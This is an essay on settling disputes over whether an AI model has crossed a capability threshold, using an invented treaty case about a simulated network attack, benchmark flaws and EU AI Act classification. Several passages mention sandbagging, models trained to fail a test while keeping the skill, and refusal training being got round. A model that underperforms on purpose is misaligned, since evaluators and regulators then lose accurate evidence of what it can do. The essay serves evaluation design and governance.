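# Deciding disputed claims that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

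## What a dispute over an AI capability threshold is about

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a rule begins to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The rule may be a company's promise to add security measures, a law requiring developers to notify a regulator, or a treaty under which states forbid the model. Whoever applies the rule has to determine whether a model has reached that level, but competent testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. When the testers work for rival governments, neither side has much reason to trust the other's conclusion. One remedy is to refer the technical question to a panel of experts whom both sides accepted beforehand.

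Regulators can also set thresholds on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Some experts liked compute thresholds because compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, while others objected that developers can game them. The experts widely agreed, though, that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Capability is more closely related to the harms people fear, but it is much harder to measure.

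### Models and how people test them

The models at issue are mostly large neural networks of the kind behind chatbots. A model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model does well at predicting text or solving tasks. Nobody can yet reliably tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Most users of the leading commercial models don't have a copy and use the model through a website or programming interface that the developer controls.

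Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. Many keep changing a model after release, so one product name can cover several sets of weights. A common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as worked solutions to computer security exercises. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a narrow kind of task for a small fraction of the original training cost.

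An evaluation tests a model under set conditions. Some evaluations are lists of questions with known answers. To learn whether a model can attack a computer network, evaluators usually set up a closed copy of a network, give the model a goal inside it, and see how far it gets. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluators also need a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a real machine and returns the results. The same model may fail at a task with a poor scaffold and complete it easily with a good one.

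Building a better scaffold is part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Evaluators may also rewrite the instructions, allow more time or fine-tune the model. Elicitation matters because a capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, not what it tends to do. A failed test shows that the model failed with that much elicitation, and another team might have got a better result. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

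Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filters that block its answers, and monitors that track what users do with it. They stop a model from using a capability but leave the capability largely in place, so a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to attack one.

People disagree about what "capability threshold" means. Schuett and colleagues' questionnaire defined it in terms of both a model's capabilities and adequate measures to contain them. It used "red line" for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the developer does to contain them. The researchers warned that neither definition is universally accepted, and that some readers take "capability threshold" to mean the capability alone. Under that narrower meaning, good filters are a response to crossing a threshold and do not affect whether the model crossed it. A government signing a ban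 would want to know which meaning the ban uses.

### Where thresholds exist today

At the end of November 2026, no treaty in force set a capability threshold for AI models. Such thresholds appear mainly in the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves and in European Union law, where the AI Act has its own procedure for classifying the most capable models. A company that applies its own framework decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold. The experts in the 2024 survey generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how people set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. States that test their own companies' models would face a similar temptation.

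United Nations talks have moved towards shared testing but stopped well short of a ban. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that his proposal includes common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He also asked for comparable assessments and common terminology between countries, according to *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) from the Emirati news agency WAM.

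The summit did not aim at a treaty or at binding rules. The Romanian agency Mediafax, in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, described its purpose as finding common principles and methods that states can adapt to their own national systems. A framework like that could give a future threshold the test methods it would need, without creating the threshold. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work passes to his successor. The General Assembly has an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance follows in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

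The United States and China, whose companies make most of the leading models, are talking to each other separately. In May 2026 their presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which promised to end a two-year freeze, according to the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September they added a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use different names for the dialogue. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred word for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI dialogue. The difference is harmless in a press release, but negotiators would have to agree on the central term of a ban.

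US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to use these talks to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen later in November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to the same newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so an expert panel would have no text to apply. VOA also quoted Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology,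 which makes a binding threshold unlikely while he holds that view.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which the G20 group of large economies would agree at its summit in November 2027. One of its four principles would let independent experts assess how well companies manage risks, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, expects to publish proposed international technical standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On the same day Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation. It includes mandatory safety thresholds, independent testing and government authority to block models that fail, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Both the compact and the legislation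 are still proposals.

### An invented dispute

No such treaty exists, so the following case is invented. State A and State B belong to a treaty that bans any model that completes a specified simulated network attack, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. In the simulation, the model starts outside a closed network and has to reach a protected server inside it. A developer in State B builds a new model. State A's laboratory tests it and reports 6 successes in 10 attempts, while State B's laboratory reports 3 in 10. State A declares that the treaty bans the model, and State B replies that its own test shows the opposite.

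It is tempting to average the two results. That gives 9 successes in 20, just under half, and State B wins. But averaging makes sense only if both laboratories ran the same test on the same model with the same effort, and the two scores contain no information about that. Someone else might propose taking the higher score, on the ground that a model which has done a thing can do it. State A would then win, and wrongly, if its laboratory had given the model some help that the treaty rules out or had simply had a lucky run. Neither shortcut avoids the need to find out what each laboratory did. A panel would have to work through at least these questions:

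1. What does the rule mean? The drafters may have cared about this one simulation and nothing else, or they may have chosen it as a sign of a wider ability to break into networks. The words "without human help" also need a reading. Human engineers wrote the scaffold, and somebody has to say whether that counts.
2. Which model did each laboratory test? State A may have used the version on sale to the public while State B used a checkpoint that it got from the developer.
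3. Under what conditions? The laboratories may have allowed different amounts of time, built different scaffolds, or disagreed about fine-tuning. If State B left the safeguards switched on, some of its seven failures may have been refusals.
4. How large is the error? Ten attempts are few, and a model's results vary from one attempt to the next. The laboratories may also have differed over what counts as completing the attack.
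5. What other evidence is there? The panel might look at logs of the attempts, scores on related tests, the developer's internal records, or reports of what the model has done in the world outside the laboratory.
6. For how long does the answer hold? The weights may stay exactly as they are while somebody writes a better scaffold for them, and next year's test may give 8 in 10.

The panel has to settle some of these questions before others. It cannot say how uncertain a success rate is until it knows which success rate the treaty refers to, and that depends on what the rule means and which conditions are permitted. The panel may find that both laboratories worked carefully and correctly answered different questions, for instance because one tested the model with its safeguards and the other without them. In that case the states disagree about the treaty, and further testing will not resolve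 their disagreement.

### The panel's finding and the states' decision

The panel's finding is its conclusion on the technical question of whether a certain version of the model, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, completes the attack in at least half of its attempts, and it includes how sure the panel is. The states then make a separate, political decision about how to respond. They may require State B to withdraw the model, allow State A to retaliate, give the developer some months to comply, or amend the treaty because the test has turned out to be a poor one.

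There are decent reasons to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold separately from how to respond. Experts on AI evaluation have no special knowledge of sanctions or of the consequences of a confrontation between the two states, and they do not answer to either public. The separation also protects the evidence. If an unfavourable finding automatically led to a heavy penalty, each government would press harder to fill the panel with loyal members, and the members would have the penalty in mind with every technical choice. Agreeing that a model had crossed a threshold would not settle the response either. Most participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues thought that companies should disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else companies should do.

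The panel's finding can't be fully separated from political decisions, because someone has to choose how sure the panel must be before it reports a crossing. With a low standard, the panel will report crossings for some harmless models, and with a high one it will clear some dangerous ones. Choosing between those mistakes is a political decision about who should bear the risk. The treaty can set the standard before any dispute arises, when neither state knows whose model will come before the panel. If it doesn't, the panel will have to choose the standard itself, perhaps without admitting it.

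Separating the finding from the response also lets a government accept an awkward finding and then do nothing. That is a real drawback, but merging the two stages has drawbacks too. In June 2026 a US directive led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 model for 18 days, and Biometric Update observed that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it. A published finding would at least give the parties something definite to contest. In the invented dispute, the panel might find that State B's model had crossed the threshold, and State A might still agree to let the developer keep it in a single secured facility. The finding would stand, and the next panel could rely on it.

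## Thresholds defined by a test and thresholds defined by ability

The treaty in the invented dispute has a test-based threshold, which applies when a model reaches a set score on a named test run by a set protocol. Written out in full, the rule might be:

> No member shall allow a model that completes Simulation 1 in at least five of ten attempts under the protocol in the annex.

The annex would fix the scaffold, the time allowed, the state of the safeguards and the sign that the attack has succeeded. The drafters could instead have chosen an ability-based threshold, which applies when a model is able to do a described thing, however somebody shows it:

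> No member shall allow a model that can, without human help, break into a defended computer network and take over a protected server.

Under the test rule, the panel decides the claim solely on ten runs of Simulation 1. Under the ability rule, it could also rely on a different simulation, the log of a real intrusion, or a demonstration by engineers with a better scaffold.

Proposals for bans tend to describe conduct or abilities. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a set of red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. None of the red lines names a test. One would forbid any system that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted both abilities and tests. It forbade giving non-ABM missiles the capability to counter strategic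 missiles, and also forbade testing them "in an ABM mode".

A model can cross the test threshold without having the ability. Suppose somebody published a full solution to Simulation 1, including the passwords and the route to the server, and State B's developer collected it with the rest of its web training data. The model succeeds in nine attempts out of ten by repeating the solution. When evaluators change the passwords and put a different weakness in the network, it succeeds in none. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes a man called Kevin who seems able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, but has only memorised the right answer for each vase in the test. His score is good evidence that he recognises those vases, but no evidence that he can spot a new forgery.

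A model that has only memorised a solution may still have crossed an ability threshold, though. If the published solution exploits a fault in software that thousands of real networks run, a model that can only repeat it can still break into those networks. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, noting that Kevin can do his job if the auctioneer he works for only ever shows him vases he has seen before. A panel applying the ability rule would therefore have to decide which networks the drafters had in mind.

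A capable model can also fail the test. Suppose the scoring program for Simulation 1 counts an attempt as a success only if the model leaves a file with a particular name on the server, but the instructions don't include that name. A model that takes over the server in all ten attempts but names the file differently would score zero.

### The argument for a test

The argument for a test-based threshold is that a ban should give clear notice of what it forbids, be quick for a panel to apply, and leave the panel little discretion. If a fixed test does better than a description of the ability on all three, the treaty should use a test.

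A developer that knows the test can run it before release and find out whether its model crosses the threshold. Vague wording gives no such warning. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The researchers concede that vague wording may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word.

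A developer that knows the test also knows how to get round it. A ban reverses the usual incentive to score well, so State B's developer could train its model to fail Simulation 1 while leaving its wider skill at breaking into networks intact. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed, with a mean of 1.20 on a scale from −2 to 2, that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The treaty could keep Simulation 1 secret, but then the developer would lose the notice that justified having a test. A compromise would be to publish the kind of task and the scoring rules, and to build a new network for each dispute. That would work well against memorised answers, but less well against a developer that trains its model to fail the whole kind of task.

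Ten runs of a simulation might take days, while an open inquiry into what a model can do could take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. But a test gives a quick decision only if nobody disputes the test itself. A state that loses has a strong reason to look for faults in the test, and checking a test properly is slow.

The premise about discretion is the strongest of the three. A model that completes five attempts has crossed the threshold, whoever sits on the panel. Schuett and colleagues found more agreement that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56) than with any of their other 97 statements. Support for expressing thresholds in numbers was much weaker (0.62), and about a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Experts seem to care more about whether a threshold can be verified than whether it is expressed in numbers.

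Defining a threshold by a test also gives discretion to the people who write the test. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what being capable means. Most AI evaluations average the results, as if each score were the model's true score plus a random error. Item response theory, which many standardised exams for people use, estimates ability from which questions a candidate gets right as well as how many, so two models with the same average can receive different estimates. Other theories represent capability as a list of separate skills, and they differ on whether a task requires all of its skills or whether any one of them may be enough.

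The choice between those versions would matter for Simulation 1. Suppose the attack requires a model to find a way in, move between machines and then take over the server. A model that can do everything except find the way in scores zero if only complete attacks count, but it might score ten with a scaffold that supplied the missing step. The decision to count only complete attacks is therefore a substantial one. The objection has less force for a treaty than for an ordinary benchmark, because the treaty's drafters make that decision before any dispute arises.

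### Faulty tests and outgrown tests

The best-documented faults are in tests of programming. SWE-bench gives a model a description of a problem in an open-source software project. The model changes the code, and automatic checks determine whether it succeeded. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks, chosen in an earlier review meant to remove bad ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a re-examination of 138 of the 500 that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified the faults they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138.

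In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required a particular implementation detail and so rejected many correct solutions. In one, the checks tried to import a function by its exact name and stopped with an error when the code had no such function. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for things the task description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from SymPy, a mathematics library, where the programmers had originally fixed three separate problems at once. The task description covered only one, and OpenAI reports that models often fixed that one and then failed the checks for the other two.

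OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the audit does not give an error rate for the whole set and was unlikely to catch checks that accept bad solutions. Even so, with 82 faulty tasks in 500, a model that solved all the others would score about 84% and fall short of a treaty threshold set at 90%. A model that had memorised the programmers' original repairs could score higher without being more able, because those repairs pass the faulty checks. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce original repairs for some tasks, which suggests that the repairs were in their training data.

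OpenAI encouraged other developers to switch to a newer set called SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that set too, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI uses such measurements in safety decisions and warns that flawed ones can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. In the invented dispute, State A would be the one to complain about faults like these, because they make an able model look weak.

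A sound test can also become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and its hardest problems make up Tier 4. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and went on to solve the one problem that no model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell the best models apart, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

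If a treaty signed in July 2025 had set its threshold at 50% on Tier 4, its members would have had to decide in June 2026 whether the corrected set replaced the original. By September, the threshold would have done little to distinguish the strongest models from one another. If every new model crossed it, the ban would still apply, but the members may have meant to forbid only the most dangerous models.

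Evaluators can still learn something from a saturated test by looking beyond the score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares ways of judging models from transcripts, the records of what a model did during each attempt. Comparing transcripts in pairs gave the best results. Every part of a transcript held useful information, though in some fields the model's reasoning and tool use were informative and its messages were not. A panel applying a pure test rule could not use this evidence, because only the score counts under such a rule.

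### The argument for ability

The drafters of a ban on network attacks care about real networks rather than Simulation 1, and an ability rule refers to real networks directly. Harding and Sharadin use the term "operationalisation gap" for the difference between what a benchmark measures and the capability that people care about once a model is in use. They think every benchmark has such a gap and that the gaps persist for complex capabilities. They also think some capabilities may never have a good benchmark. Their example is making novel pathogens, because training a model that might have that capability would itself be dangerous.

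An ability rule also remains valid when methods change. If the annex specifies a scaffold from 2026, the test rule measures what a model can do with that scaffold, even after attackers have better ones. A rule worded as "able to break into a defended computer network" needs no amendment. Researchers are trying to make claims about ability predictive. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) supports ability-oriented evaluation, in which evaluators mark each task by how much it demands of several underlying abilities, infer a model's profile from its results, and use the profile to predict its results on tasks with untried combinations of demands. If the predictions hold up, a panel could draw some conclusions about how a model would perform on networks outside the simulation. But the predictions depend on an accurate profile, and two states could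 disagree about the profile just as they disagree about a score.

The greatest difficulty is proving that a model lacks an ability. One success under permitted conditions is strong evidence that a model has the ability, unless luck or memorization explains it, but failures are evidence only about the conditions that evaluators tried. Harding and Sharadin cite work in which researchers substantially improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how they split the input text into pieces, which few people would think to try. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that three models produced a type of answer in 80% to 87% of trials when researchers asked for it outright. This check was exploratory, with 30 trials for each model, and concerned harmless ways of explaining solutions, but it illustrates that ordinary use may not reveal what a model can produce on request.

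A single failure is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer as possible causes of failure, and treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar tasks. If the treaty required State B to prove that its model cannot break into networks, State B could never complete the proof. If it required State A to prove that the model can, State A would need access to a model that State B's developer controls.

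The word "able" is also vague unless the rule states the conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, defines capability as a probability of success above a set bound within a limited computing budget. Tasks with a probability close to zero are effectively impossible for the model, and it sometimes solves the tasks in between. Somebody has to choose the bound, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses.

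State B's result shows how much depends on that choice. A model that completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts falls short of one half. But if its true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, it has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who can try ten times unnoticed would consider that model able to carry out the attack, but one whose first failure sets off an alarm might not. An ability rule therefore needs to specify a success rate, a number of attempts, a budget and the target, and each addition makes the rule a little more like a test.

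The drafters must also say whose ability they mean. Harding and Sharadin distinguish between a claim that a model can write malicious software and a claim that inexperienced programmers can write it with the model's help, and they leave the relation between the two to other work. The red lines of 2024 contain both kinds of claim. The one on cyberattacks concerns what a system does autonomously, while the one on weapons of mass destruction concerns systems that substantially increase other people's ability to design such weapons. Help from human engineers would therefore violate the protocol in a test of the cyberattack line, but a test of the weapons line has to measure what people can do with the model.

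### What it means to say that a model can do something

Philosophers have long argued about what it means for a person to be able to do something. The conditional analysis, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, holds that a person who would succeed at something if she tried is able to do it. Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to AI models after ruling out simpler accounts.

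A single success does not show that a model has an ability. They imagine a program that picks each piece of text at random, which has some tiny chance of producing any answer, and nobody would credit it with every ability. So success must be reliable. They think most practitioners assume roughly that a model is able to do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. But Kevin with his memorised vases meets that standard. So did BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Researchers found that BERT relied largely on shortcuts such as counting the words the two statements share, and its results fell when they wrote examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

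Harding and Sharadin therefore add the condition about trying. On their definition, a model is able to do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience and don't claim that the model has intentions.

They propose a practical check on whether an output counts as an attempt. The output should change when evaluators change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when they change something that doesn't. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. But it still outputs 57 if he replaces 23 with 24, so it was following the instruction, not adding. For Simulation 1, evaluators could replace the weakness in the network and see whether the model changes its attack,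 then reword the instructions and see whether it keeps the same attack.

To decide whether a model has an ability, evaluators then proceed in this order:

1. They choose what counts as doing the thing, and prepare many tasks.
2. They run the model on those tasks under several sets of conditions.
3. They discard every output that does not count as an attempt, by a check they fixed beforehand.
4. They conclude that the model is able if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in the attempts that remain.

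The discarding step could reverse the result in the invented dispute. State B's laboratory counted 3 successes and 7 failures. Suppose 5 of the failures were refusals. They were not attempts, so the evaluators discard them, and the model has succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts. That is more than half, but 5 attempts are very little evidence. Harding and Sharadin also warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

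This procedure handles refusals sensibly, but it gives evaluators a lot of power over how to classify poor runs. State A will want to classify every poor run as a refusal or as sandbagging, and State B will want to classify it as an honest failure. A check that the evaluators fix in advance narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because a model that fails on purpose may produce the same output as one that cannot do the task. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge similar limits. Their check cannot distinguish abilities that look identical from outside, and in some tasks any change to the input matters. They suggest that researchers may sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings.

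Their account does explain why safeguards leave a capability largely in place. Training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries a task and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. A perfect filter would remove the ability from the combined system of model and filter, but not from the model itself. A treaty that bans models with a given ability would therefore ban a model behind a perfect filter, unless its text applied the ban only to whole systems.

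The conditional analysis has a famous counterexample from the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer. In one version, a dancer would dance well if she tried, but the thought of trying makes her so nervous that she can't. The conditional is true, but it seems wrong to say she is able to dance. The equivalent for AI would be a model whose training had made it incapable of attempting an attack. Harding and Sharadin admit that the case is a problem for their definition. They could adopt an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues, who ask whether the agent has some other action practically available that, if she tried it, would typically lead her to succeed. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, replies to Mandelkern and colleagues and attributes the force of the counterexample to the structure of analyses that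 depend on trying.

A panel doesn't need to wait for agreement on what "can" means. Harding and Sharadin regard a model perfectly trained to refuse as hypothetical for now, because users get round refusal training with clever prompts and further training easily undoes it. If such a model appeared, the drafters' purpose would matter more than the analysis of "can". The model might satisfy members worried about a public chatbot but not those worried about thieves copying the weights.

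Some scientists recommend a more sceptical view, that behaviour alone is no evidence of a cognitive capability unless the system has some further feature that justifies the inference. Their reason is that people readily see minds where there are none. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines this view. The view is relevant to a threshold for deception, which may involve more than producing false statements, but much less relevant to one for network attacks, because a program that reliably takes over new networks is dangerous whether or not it understands anything.

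### An ability rule with a test attached

The drafters do not have to choose one kind of threshold. They could make ability the rule and use the test as a presumption:

> No member shall allow a model that can, without human help, break into a defended computer network and take over a protected server. If a model completes Simulation 1 in at least five of ten attempts under the protocol in the annex, the panel shall presume that it has this ability unless the member responsible for the model proves otherwise.

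The EU's AI Act already takes roughly this approach, using training compute instead of a test score. Anti-doping tribunals have also treated some laboratory limits as evidence of a violation rather than as the rule itself.

In the invented dispute, State A's 6 successes in 10 would create the presumption if its laboratory had followed the protocol. To rebut it, State B could prove that the model had memorised the solution by showing that the model fails when the passwords and the weakness change. State B's own result of 3 in 10 would not be enough unless it explained why the two laboratories' results differed. If the panel were still unsure at the end, the presumption would stand and the model would fall under the ban.

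Putting the burden on State B makes sense because its developer has the evidence. Harding and Sharadin point out that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has memorised a test when they cannot see its training data. Under the hybrid rule, a developer that keeps the data secret loses the argument. State B would object that it may have good commercial or security reasons for secrecy, so the treaty might have to let a few panel members inspect the data in confidence.

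A low score should not create the opposite presumption, that the model lacks the ability. If it did, a laboratory could clear a model by testing it badly, and a developer could clear one by training it to fail Simulation 1. State A should still be able to show the ability with other evidence, but it should bear the burden of proof. A developer whose model scores low therefore never gets a guarantee that the model will be found below the threshold. This is a real loss for anyone who wanted a test because it would give clear notice.

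The hybrid is slower than the pure test rule and allows more discretion. If State B could challenge the presumption on any ground and for as long as it liked, every finding would turn into an open-ended inquiry. The treaty could limit the grounds to faults in the test, departures from the protocol and memorised answers, set a deadline, and keep the restrictions in force until the panel decides. If the list were too strict, faulty tasks would decide cases that nobody could reopen, as under the pure test rule. The treaty could reasonably start with a short list and add a ground when a case shows that one is missing.

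A presumption is also easier to fix than a rule. If Simulation 1 turned out to be too easy, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, the members could put a harder simulation in the annex without changing the ban. They would need to agree beforehand on who may change the annex and by what vote, because a state that controlled the test would decide which models are presumed to have crossed the threshold.

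## How EU law and draft treaties draw the line and let it be contested

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing in force to the hybrid rule. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on the companies ("providers") behind models "with systemic risk". A provider must test such a model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It may keep selling the model, so it loses much less from classification than it would from a ban. But the Act has a written procedure for providers to dispute a classification, while the draft treaties offer much less.

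### What counts as a high-impact capability

Article 51 of the Act sets out two routes to the classification. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It also qualifies if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in an annex. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

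The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The definition compares models with one another and doesn't mention any particular danger. A model could therefore stop qualifying without any change to its weights, because other developers had released stronger ones. If every developer stopped at a modest level, the best models would still qualify. This suits a law meant to keep up with the leading companies, but it would work badly for the ban in the invented dispute, because State B's model might become lawful as soon as a few rivals overtook it.

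The definition also depends on what somebody has "recorded", and Article 51 names no benchmark, scaffold or score. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the law gives providers a loose set of risks to assess without specifying which technical evaluations provide meaningful evidence about them. The Commission can fill this gap through secondary legislation, which Article 51 lets it use to change the compute figure and add benchmarks. It would then both write the test and rule on disputes about it, although the European Parliament and the member states can block such legislation.

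Annex XIII lists the criteria for the second route. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, mentions several: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business customers and other users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Some of these have little to do with capability. The Commission could count a model's popularity towards a classification, and a provider that objected would then be arguing about customer numbers as well as test results.

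### How a provider can object

The procedure begins with the provider, which must notify the Commission under Article 52 within two weeks after its model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Recital 112 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) justifies the second date on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

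The provider may present its objections "with its notification", and Article 52 mentions no later opportunity. A provider that has notified early must argue about the capabilities of a model it hasn't finished training. It can use smaller models to forecast results, but it can't test the finished model. In the invented dispute, even State B's ten attempts would come too late to include with the notification.

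In its objection, the provider must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks although it meets the condition. Systemic risks are, roughly, harms that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society. On a literal reading, the provider accepts that its model has high-impact capabilities and disputes only the risk. The Commission's guidelines seem to differ. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) summarises them as allowing a provider to contest the presumption with a demonstration based on the model's capabilities.

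The difference matters most for safeguards. A provider arguing about risk could say that its filters stop users from misusing the model, but filters are of little help in an argument about capability. Article 52 doesn't define "specific characteristics", so a provider could try either argument.

The weight given to safety relative to capability can greatly change a model's rating. Emmerson and colleagues ran 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks, after rewording the items and placing them in simulated conversations and tasks. Each model received a safety score *s*, with 100 the best. Their dashboard combines *s* with a separate capability score *c* by the formula s^(1−w) × (100−c)^w, and the user chooses the weight *w* between 0 and 1. A hypothetical model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 would be rated 80 if *w* is 0, about 63 if *w* is 0.5, and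 50 if *w* is 1. A provider relying on its safeguards would want *w* close to 0.

The researchers also rescored the same answers, counting only a model's worst answer to each item instead of its average, and scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A provider could submit the average and the Commission could reply with the worst case, without either having made a mistake. The index doesn't measure legal compliance, as Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge, and the Commission has no duty to use it.

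The provider also bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and it has not demonstrated that the model presents no systemic risks, the Commission rejects the objection and the classification stands. Article 52 doesn't define "sufficiently substantiated", set a deadline for the Commission's answer, or require the Commission to run a test or consult outside experts. It also has no express rule on the model's status while the Commission decides.

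The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if the provider has not notified the Commission or the model falls outside the presumption. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under the annex criteria, but it must wait six months and give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

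This right to request reassessment doesn't expressly extend to a provider whose objection the Commission has rejected. The difference is hard to justify. Suppose two companies have similar models, one above the compute figure and one below it. The Commission rejects the first company's objection and designates the second company's model. If new tests a year later show that both models are harmless, only the second company has an express right to request reassessment.

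Either company could still go to court, because EU law generally allows a company to seek annulment of a Commission decision addressed to it. EU judges usually give the Commission wide discretion in complex technical assessments and look for manifest errors. They would probably examine the Commission's procedure and reasoning more closely than its reading of the test results, and would be unlikely to decide for themselves what the model can do.

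### The scientific panel and the power to test

The Commission also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve renewable 24-month terms. No country may have more than three nationals on it, and the members include people from the United States, China, Britain and Canada, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel advises on classification and evaluation methods, among other tasks, but can't classify a model itself.

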